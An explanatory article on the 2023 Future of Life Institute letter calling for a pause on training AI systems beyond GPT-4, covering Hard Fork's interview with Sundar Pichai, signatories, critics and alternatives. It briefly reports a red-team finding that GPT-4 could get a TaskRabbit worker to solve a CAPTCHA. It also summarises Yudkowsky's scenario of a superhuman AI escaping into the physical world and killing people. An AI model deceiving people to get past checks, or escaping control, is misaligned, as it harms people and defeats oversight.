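# Hard Fork and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

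## The episode, the letter and the people who signed it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. It dated the letter 22 March 2023 and published it overnight on 28–29 March, two weeks after GPT-4's release. On 31 March Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, published an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in which they raised the letter with him. He did not commit Google to a pause. The exchange matters more because Google was one of the few companies able to do what FLI wanted.

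### The episode

This account of the conversation is based on podcast listings and independent press reports, above all *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), a Fortune article published the same day. The account does not use the recording or the Times's transcript.

The public listing for The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on Bard, A.I. 'Whiplash' ...* (2023) has a running time of 46 minutes and 35 seconds and Pichai as the only guest. Its summary describes Google's awkward position after OpenAI's ChatGPT and other chatbots beat it to market. The company could scramble to catch up or move slowly because the technology might do harm. The summary doesn't mention the letter, but the show notes list it under additional reading, next to an item on the "code red" that ChatGPT caused inside Google. Mollman quotes Pichai's answers about the letter, so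 it certainly came up in the interview, which was about Google and its competitors. There is no good evidence of a separate segment in which Roose and Newton discussed the letter by themselves.

A week later, on 7 April, the hosts discussed AI again, this time with the Times columnist Ezra Klein. According to its listing, The New York Times' *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023) covers the changes AI might bring, the failings of current business models and what governments could do. The letter would have fitted that discussion, but the listing doesn't mention it, so the Pichai interview remains the only episode confirmed to mention it.

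The show was about six months old at the time. Roose was then a journalist at the Times, and Newton had founded the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton (2026) recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* that they pitched the podcast in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency, which was already in decline when they launched in autumn 2022. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later. The hosts began to invite executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies, and from the start pressed them on how they meant to build their systems safely. In February 2023 Roose published a long and unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Newton credits it with bringing AI safety to a mainstream audience, though it also brought Roose some ridicule. The question to Pichai therefore fit what the hosts had been doing for months.

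*Hard Fork* ended in September 2026. On 16 September, NPR, the American public radio network, announced that it would make a twice-weekly successor, *Machine Gods*, with Roose and Newton, and that it planned a radio version for early 2027 (NPR, 2026). The podcast had started by 22 October, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

### What the letter asked for

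*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is about two pages long. FLI began by complaining that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood information channels with propaganda. FLI argued that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, and that labs should develop powerful AI only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

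FLI also used OpenAI's own words to argue for a pause. In February OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows. "That point is now", FLI replied. This was effective rhetoric, but FLI wanted training to pause, which went further than the limit on growth OpenAI had contemplated.

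FLI asked all AI labs to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training, in which a model learns from data on a large number of chips, comes before any public release, so the pause would have applied well before a system became a product. The pause was to include all the key actors and be public and verifiable, so presumably no lab would have had to take its rivals' word that they had stopped. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

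FLI left much of this undefined. On the first day, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter didn't define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify the pause. FLI addressed the first point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It wrote that most researchers agree that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system is, and that a pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, but it didn't propose a figure. The letter also didn't make clear how much time "quickly" allowed, or which governments FLI had in mind.

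The letter asked the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that met the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this standard and cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a weaker test, because a system can pose no unreasonable risk and still leave reasonable doubt about its safety.

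The letter also called for research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, among other qualities. It urged developers to help policymakers speed up the building of AI governance. This would include new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. On 12 April FLI followed the letter with a paper recommending policies, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

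All this could hardly fit into six months, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged in its FAQs. It wrote that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help channel the political will for it. Six months was a minimum, and FLI's general rule about confidence in positive effects has no date attached, so a signatory could read the letter as a request for a short break or as the first step towards a much longer one.

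FLI was clearer about the limits of its request. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and in the letter it described the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race towards ever-larger and unpredictable models. In the FAQs it added that systems already on the market could stay in use, so ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Bard would have remained available, and companies could have kept refining them. Read literally, the letter even allowed a lab whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 to keep training until it matched GPT-4. These limits were easy to lose in summary. In the *Hard Fork* show notes, The New York Times described the letter as calling for a pause "in the development of A.I.", the broader demand that FLI had explicitly said it was not making.

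### Who wrote it, and how false names got onto it

FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to the FAQs, they consulted AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories did not help write it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose name led most of the headlines and whose motives critics soon questioned. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, told Reuters that Musk had played no role in the drafting (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT study of the early signatories, reports that FLI approached and signed up hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

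The public list of signatories was unreliable almost from the start. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates at the top of it while the letter was still under press embargo. Altman's name was the more surprising, since it made him appear to be calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that the list also included impersonators of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and of Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta.

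FLI took down the false names and posted a notice saying that it was still collecting signatures but would not display new ones until its vetting had caught up. The notice also said that FLI had directly verified the signatories near the top of the list, but gave no such guarantee for the rest. In its FAQs, FLI blamed an early leak: somebody had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before FLI was ready to publish widely. The leak explains the first batch of fakes, but not the return of Altman's name or the appearance of Ja Rule's, both of which came after the embargo and after Aguirre's assurance. These later cases suggest that names could still reach the public page before anyone had checked them.

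Other sources verify the best-known signatures. Gorrell noted that a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed the letter. Bengio's research institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

### The signatories

The number of signatories grew quickly and then levelled off. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported more than 1,000 names on the first night, and Kahn reported more than 1,100 the next morning. By Friday 31 March, the day of the *Hard Fork* episode, Reuters reported more than 1,800. FLI's own total was 27,565 on 5 May. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put it at more than 30,000 a year after the letter's date, and the counter on FLI's site stood at 31,810 in August 2026. VICE reported over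 30,000 within days, and Struckman and Kupiec over 50,000 within two months, both higher than FLI's own total in May. These figures may include submissions that FLI had not yet vetted or later rejected, but this is a guess.

Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, drew the most attention. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and broken with it in 2018. The AI researchers who gave the letter scientific credibility included Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning; Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; John Hopfield, the inventor of an early kind of neural network; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead drafter of a Chinese set of AI principles. The company heads who signed included Mostaque, Connor Leahy of the AI lab Conjecture and Craig Peters of Getty Images. Other signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari,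 the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the harms of social media. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, who were best placed to carry out the request, are not on the list of prominent names.

Perrigo counted at least four signatories from Google, including three from its AI laboratory DeepMind, and none from OpenAI, though he could not verify every signature. The Future of Life Institute's May version of the list names three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. So a few of Pichai's own employees had already endorsed the letter when Roose and Newton asked him about it. But four is a very small number for a company of Google's size, and Krakovna's signature is a poor guide to opinion inside DeepMind because she co-founded the institute.

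Some people also signed the letter without agreeing with all of it or expecting a pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of an actual six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the study for a university course, acknowledge that their sample is small and self-selected. Still, FLI had sought out most of these people in person, and if even they did not expect a pause, the thousands who signed later were probably not much more confident of one.

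They wanted attention instead, above all from regulators and the public, and some relief for the developers themselves. Several of those interviewed did not blame the companies, which they saw as caught in a competition that no company could leave on its own. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to be first to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

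## The case for slowing down and Google's answer

Newton endorsed the pause in his Platformer column *The AI industry really should slow down a little* on 30 March 2023, the day before the interview with Pichai came out. He wrote only for himself. Neither the column nor the press reports of the interview give Roose's view of the letter.

### Newton's column

Newton began by describing how quickly his opinion had changed. If anyone had asked him in November 2022 how AI was progressing, he might have shrugged. He enjoyed OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, but after years of hype from the big platforms, he had seen few products that lived up to it. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard followed within four months.

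Some recent developments in AI worried Newton. A fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat had spread widely the weekend before and fooled him. The founder of the investigative site Bellingcat had used the image generator Midjourney to make plausible pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. Midjourney banned him, then switched off free trials to reduce the number of fakes. BuzzFeed was experimenting with AI-written posts. Somebody had leaked a Meta language model onto the forum 4chan, and somebody else soon had it running on a laptop. OpenAI had released plug-ins that let GPT-4 interact more directly with the internet, and it did not reply when Newton asked about the dangers. Meanwhile, the big technology companies were cutting their AI ethics teams.

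None of this required a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would not have prevented any of it. The examples support Newton's case less directly, as signs that people were already struggling to keep up with the systems they had.

Newton accepted much of the criticism the letter drew in its first two days, including that it made AI companies look more powerful than they were and that its list of signatories was unreliable. He also mentioned Ezra Klein's argument that the business models behind AI matter more than its speed. He called these "good and necessary criticisms", and added that he applied "a pretty steep discount" to anything Musk said. But he found the signatories' collective argument persuasive. AI seemed to him to be changing almost too fast for people to process, and a brief pause felt like "a minor request in the grand scheme of things". In a newsletter about the letter,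 the Future of Life Institute gave nearly the same reason as its key message: "Our societies need time to adapt."

Newton's argument is more modest than the letter's. It requires only that AI could change the job market, the information environment, cybersecurity and geopolitics faster than institutions could respond, not that nonhuman minds might replace people. It also doesn't depend on who signed the letter, so Newton could discount Musk heavily with little harm to his case.

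Newton had some idea of how to use the time. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI had hired a "red team", outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They found, among other things, that the model could get an unwitting worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots. Aviv Ovadya, a member of that team, thought this kind of testing too narrow because it doesn't show how a model's release will affect schools, journalism or military operations. He proposed "violet teaming", in which experts from such fields get a model before the public does and use it to build defences against its misuse. Newton liked the proposal and thought companies could adopt it voluntarily or a new federal agency could require it, but he regarded it as only part of the regulation needed. Nobody had decided whether models as big as GPT-4 should run on laptops, how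 much access they should have to the internet, or which agency should be in charge, and he expected a "sclerotic" government to take a long time to settle these questions.

He concluded from covering social media that "the speed of the internet often works against us". Lies travel faster than moderators can deal with them, and hate speech can lead to violence before tempers cool. He thought networks became more resilient when they slowed viral posts or added context to them. But a network can slow a viral post without its rivals' agreement, whereas FLI wanted several rivals to stop training models that nobody had used yet. The comparison with social media fits a slower release of new models better than it fits a halt in training.

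Newton alternated between describing a pause in development and a pause in release. He first described the request as a pause in the "development" of larger language models. Later he found it reassuring to know that no larger models would be released for some months, and in his last lines he wrote of slowing their release. A company that kept training privately for six months but released nothing would have given Newton much of what he described while completely violating FLI's pause.

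He admitted he did not know whether AI would cause the havoc that "some alarmists" predicted, but thought it more likely if the industry kept going at full speed. Slowing down, he wrote, was not a complete answer but could give people a chance to develop one. He did not explain how competing companies would all stop at the same time.

### Did the labs want a pause?

The Future of Life Institute partly answered that in its FAQs, published on the same day as the interview. It wrote that it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause" but might feel driven by their rivals to keep building bigger models. A public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. If this is right, the rivalry between the labs is a reason for the letter rather than an objection to it, because each company would be glad to slow down and is waiting for an assurance that the others will too.

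FLI's evidence was thin. It pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had publicly acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, but a company can want regulation and still want to train its next model.

Later evidence is stronger, at least about the competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Their statements make FLI's belief look less naive than it may have looked in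 2023. But these executives were facing far more capable systems, and Berkowitz suggests that they may also have hoped to head off harsher legislation, so we can still only guess what they wanted in March 2023.

### Pichai's answers

Pichai told the hosts that "the spirit of it is good" and that he thought the letter was meant as "a conversation starter", Mollman reported. But it was "not fully clear to me", he said, "how you would do something like that today". One of the hosts (Mollman does not say which) asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Pichai replied. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", and thought the proposal needed a lot more work.

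Pichai's reply about "others" is a good objection, but only to Google stopping alone. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, so if it had stopped, the companies ahead of it would have carried on and the public would have been little safer. The reply was also a fair answer to the question, which was about one company's engineers. But FLI had asked all the labs to stop together so that none would be in the position Pichai described. He could have said that Google would pause if OpenAI and the rest did, but Mollman reports no such offer.

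His doubt about how to carry out a pause goes further, because it applies even if every lab is willing. FLI had named no computing threshold and no way to check compliance. But this objection is to the letter as FLI drafted it, and a supporter could answer it by supplying the missing details.

The remark about governments rules out a purely voluntary pause, which was FLI's first request, but if anything it supports the government moratorium that FLI wanted as a fallback. Pichai did not draw that conclusion. He told the hosts that AI was too important not to regulate and "too important an area not to regulate well", and Mollman took him to be agreeing to regulation but not to a moratorium. Pichai kept to this position in May, when he wrote in the Financial Times asking for rules that balance "innovation and potential harms", as Fortune (2023) reported. Such rules might slow some projects,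 but they would fall far short of a halt.

Only one of Pichai's answers, the mildest, comes close to rejecting the idea itself: "we need to take our time thinking about these things". FLI had asked for an immediate pause to give people time to think, whereas Pichai proposed to do the thinking while training continued. In the same interview he denied issuing a "code red" at Google but confirmed that he was urging his teams to move quickly on language models, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*. Describing the letter as a conversation starter made its request easier to decline, though many of the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed saw the letter in much the same way.

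He refused even though he accepted that the danger could be real. Asked whether AI could lead to the destruction of humanity, he answered that there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that this was "in one of the possibility ranges", without saying how likely it was. Two weeks later he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that there seemed to be "a mismatch" between the pace of the technology and the pace at which institutions can adapt, a remark quoted by Competition Policy International. Newton had stated his own premise in almost the same words.

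Instead of a pause, Pichai offered care over products. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had built Bard on a lightweight version of its language model LaMDA and had deliberately not yet connected it to its most capable models. He told the Times that Google would "be bold and ship things" but would be very responsible about it, which Fortune (2023) called commendable "in a way". He also praised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT, saying this let society adapt to the technology and understand it. Pichai thought that people adapt to AI by using it, while Newton thought they needed a rest from new models. The pause would have allowed for both, since it left existing chatbots in use.

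The question about the email came up again after the chief executives' statements in September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies already in the lead. Hassabis had said that the direction was right and that the details needed working through, a warmer answer than Pichai's in 2023 but with the same reservation. Google was still willing to accept rules for everybody, but not to fall behind. In an October 2026 podcast interview, Pichai called it non-negotiable that Google have enough computing power to stay at the frontier. He also wanted common industry standards and independent evaluators, modelled on accounting rules and auditors, according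 to 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese report of the conversation.

### Klein's alternative

Klein also wanted AI to slow down, but he thought a pause alone was the wrong thing to ask for. He explained why in July 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, three months after he was a guest on *Hard Fork*. He said that "We're going to slow you down" was not a winning political position, and that "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" was a better one, because it slows companies down for a reason that voters and legislators already accept in other industries. In the United States, for example, companies can't cut every corner to build a nuclear power plant faster.

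Klein's main example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a system arrives at its output. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had made explainability one of the aims of his framework for AI legislation, although people had told him it might be impossible. Klein agreed that it might be. But he thought that if Congress required it, particularly for certain uses, development would slow because the companies "don't know how to do it yet". He believed campaigners could win a fight for a standard strict enough to make the major existing systems "null and void".

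That would have been much harsher than the letter. FLI would have left GPT-4 on the market, and its pause could have ended after six months, whereas a standard that no company can meet is a ban with no end date. Klein was aware of the difficulty and said that many other requirements would be easier to satisfy, including legal liability. A microwave oven's manufacturer is not responsible if somebody hits another person with the oven, but it is responsible if the oven explodes because it was badly made. Klein suggested making AI developers similarly liable for harm that they could reasonably have predicted, tested for or prevented. A company that expected to defend its testing in court would test more thoroughly, and so release more slowly.

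Klein had less faith in outside audits. After speaking to some of the auditors, he was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them well, so a certificate might only create false confidence. This is a problem for his own proposal, since somebody has to judge whether a system has achieved X, and equally for FLI's safety protocols, which also depended on outside auditors. Klein had also wavered on licences for training large models. Google, Meta and Microsoft could easily afford the lawyers, and he expected Congress to be uneasy about protecting a few large companies from competition.

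A rule about release also doesn't cover training, which Newton's closing lines didn't address either. That hardly matters if the main danger is a flawed product. But if the danger comes from systems that nobody can control, as FLI feared, a company could build one and use it internally without ever applying to release it. The company could be held liable in some of these cases, but only after the harm had occurred.

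Klein's political judgement has held up less well than his reasoning about incentives. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz describes other legislators as begging to stay in session to do something about the threat. Sanders's proposal was not yet law, but the idea was no longer as unpromising as it had seemed to Klein.

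His proposal deals with part of Pichai's objection. A federal standard would bind both Google and its American rivals, so none of them would have to stop first. But it would not bind Chinese laboratories, and Klein saw a second race between the United States and China. He warned that the fear of falling behind acts "like a trump card" against every other concern.

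## The backlash against the letter

Klein agreed with FLI that AI should slow down and objected mainly to the method. Other critics went further and often disagreed with one another as much as with FLI. Some thought FLI had exaggerated what AI could do, while others thought it had played down the danger.

### The researchers FLI cited

FLI cited twelve pieces of research in the letter, and four of the researchers it cited soon objected, Reuters reported on 31 March. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on large language models, with Angelina McMillan-Major. FLI cited the paper to support the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity".

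Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought FLI had misused the paper. She and her co-authors had warned against rushing to build ever larger models because they worried about concentrating power, reproducing oppression, damaging the information people rely on and wasting energy. The risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", she wrote on Twitter, in a post that VICE quoted. Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), found it ironic that FLI wanted to stop models more powerful than GPT-4 but said so little about GPT-4 itself. She mentioned African workers who earn very little for work that traumatises them, and what she called massive data theft. Mitchell, once head of ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that FLI's priorities benefited its own supporters and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

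The paper's four authors also issued a joint statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. In the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they blame present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

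Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected for a different reason. She did take existential threats seriously and had co-authored a paper arguing that existing AI could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also wanted more attention for serious risks that fall short of extinction.

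Tegmark replied that when FLI cites people, it claims only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That would answer researchers who merely disliked the pause, but Bender disputed the sentence itself, because her paper wasn't about human-competitive intelligence. FLI could have defended the citation by saying that it counted existing systems as human-competitive, as it did in its FAQs, but Bender and her co-authors rejected that description too.

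The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had a better answer to the charge of neglect. Its FAQs listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms that concerned it. FLI also noted that it had supported the EU's AI Act, an American framework for managing AI risk and arms control on autonomous weapons. It wrote that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". The letter's proposals on auditing and liability would also have applied to present harms. But Gebru's objection to the pause still holds, because the pause would not have changed GPT-4.

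Still, a halt to larger models would have interrupted the rush that Bender and her co-authors had warned about. They objected mostly to FLI's reasons, which mattered because they could influence what legislators did next. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter "essentially misdirection". She wanted companies to disclose more about their training data and their models' capabilities, and she wanted laws on where and when anyone could use the models. Hanna and Bender later made a similar case in Scientific American, asking for research and policy that would "keep the focus on not using this technology to hurt people".

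Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and one of the researchers FLI had cited, defended the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan events", which seem unlikely but would be devastating. This is a good reason to worry about more than present harms, though it doesn't show that a pause was the right response.

### Hype

Bender also called the letter "dripping with #Aihype". As Newton summarised part of her argument in his Platformer column, warnings of doom end up helping AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are. On this view, FLI was advertising the products it wanted to restrain. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reports that others in the field also suspected the letter favoured the incumbents, perhaps inadvertently.

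Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more specific about how hype could do damage. He argued that if people believe models are dangerously powerful, companies are likely to lock them down further, which would make it harder to deal with the security problems the models already have. According to VICE, he called FLI's questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of civilisation "nonsense". He did describe long-term concerns as valid, but complained that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present ones.

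FLI answered that it was not exaggerating. In the FAQs it wrote that AI systems were becoming quite general, that many leading scientists thought human-level systems achievable, and that no natural law or technical barrier ruled them out. It admitted that it might be wrong, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that people could misuse weaker systems too. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead.

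AI's progress since 2023 has made the accusation of exaggeration much harder to defend. But FLI did not answer the other half of Bender's argument, that such warnings help the companies, and even an accurate warning can be good publicity. It is hard to say how much this letter helped them, since ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment before the letter appeared.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, signed the letter and accepted that it contained hype. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that he still considered the models unreliable and nowhere near human-level intelligence. But he thought they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were deploying them so quickly, with so little regulation. His position shows that a person can think AI companies oversell their models and still want the companies to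 slow down, because the models don't work well enough.

### Musk's money and motives

In the same column, Newton repeated a Forbes report that Musk was FLI's main funder and said that Musk had AI ambitions of his own. Reuters corrected its own story to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, not the primary one.

The correction was justified. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in 2015, VICE reports, and FLI's *Finances* page credits him with the seed money for the first academic grant programme in AI safety. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, making it FLI's largest listed donor. The Forbes claim may have come from a list like this. But in the same year Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8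 million, according to InfluenceWatch. That is about 160 times the Musk Foundation's gift. FLI calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and denies that either man influences its positions. Only FLI's word supports that denial, but by 2023 it hardly depended on Musk's money.

Musk's own interests are harder to dismiss. He registered X.AI in Nevada, with himself as sole director, in a filing dated 9 March 2023, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The letter was dated thirteen days later. Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* that he announced the company publicly on 12 July. A six-month pause would still have had more than two months left at that point, and Musk would probably have gained from it. FLI's proposed pause applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so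 a new company could have trained models up to that level while OpenAI waited.

Tegmark found the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious". "This is not about one company", he told Reuters. Musk didn't help draft the letter, which suggests that FLI didn't write it for him but doesn't explain why he signed.

At the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to go on record in favour of one. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, adds that he repeated his call for strong regulation there. If Musk was being honest, the remark weakens the theory that he signed to hold OpenAI back, because he could hardly have counted on a delay he didn't expect. It also makes his signature look less meaningful, since he was asking for a pause he thought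 would never affect him.

Musk had a commercial interest in the pause, as he was setting up a competitor when he endorsed it. This doesn't prove that he signed for that reason. He had been paying for safety research for eight years, and people often have mixed motives. Dori-Hacohen thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. She added that Twitter's plan to charge for research data was already hampering her laboratory's work on misinformation.

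None of this settles whether the letter was right. Musk's motives are a good reason to give his signature little weight, as Newton did, but they don't affect how dangerous GPT-4's successors would be or whether anyone could control them. Marcus argued that people should judge the letter "by what it says, not who wrote it". He thought the real news was that people who weren't natural allies had signed it. He and Bengio, for example, had both signed after a heated public debate with each other in 2019.

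When Marcus announced his signature, he wrote that he had not helped draft the letter and found "things to fuss over", but supported its spirit. Mostaque of Stability AI, whose company also competed with OpenAI, went further. He tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was "the best idea", although it was the main demand of the letter he had just signed. FLI replied in the FAQs that signatories did not have to agree with the letter completely. That is reasonable for an open letter, but it makes the long list of names weaker evidence of support for a pause.

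### Yudkowsky's case for an indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent twenty years warning about the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March, he said a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought FLI had understated the problem by writing about "human-competitive" intelligence. He worried about AI that becomes smarter than humans, and thought a laboratory might build it without noticing.

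Yudkowsky expected such an AI, if anyone built it with anything like current methods, to kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human life, and that one that doesn't care would use the matter people are made of for its own purposes, even if it didn't hate them. He also expected that it wouldn't stay inside computers for long, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long, so six months would not be enough. They would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt, he argued, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

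Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power used in any training run, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After an outcry, he added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allied countries should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He also said he didn't expect anyone to adopt the plan.

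This plan depends almost entirely on the premise that superhuman AI would kill everyone by default. In the essay, Yudkowsky supports that premise mostly with analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program. Anyone who thinks the danger is real but much less certain will find it hard to justify airstrikes. But if he is right, a six-month pause is useful only as a way to get a longer one.

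Two days after Yudkowsky's essay, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made clear in its FAQs that it didn't think six months would be enough either, so their disagreement was partly about tactics. Yudkowsky thought people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know how much it would take to prevent it, while FLI began with a proposal they might accept. FLI has since moved closer to his position. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

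### LeCun's objection to the premise

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio. After somebody put his name on the letter, he tweeted that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise, but he later deleted the tweet, according to Yao's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* (2023). He explained why he disagreed on 7 April in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, which advertised the event as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023).

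LeCun said a delay in research seemed to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", according to an edited transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He favoured regulating products that reach the public, but thought restricting research would only reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. He compared AI to the printing press, which helped cause religious wars in Europe but also spread science and democracy. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater.

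This argument is in tension with LeCun's remark that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. FLI wanted to pause only the training of models beyond GPT-4, so by his own description the pause would have mainly affected product developers. He could reply that even they should be free to train whatever they like until they offer it to the public, but that would not be a defence of science.

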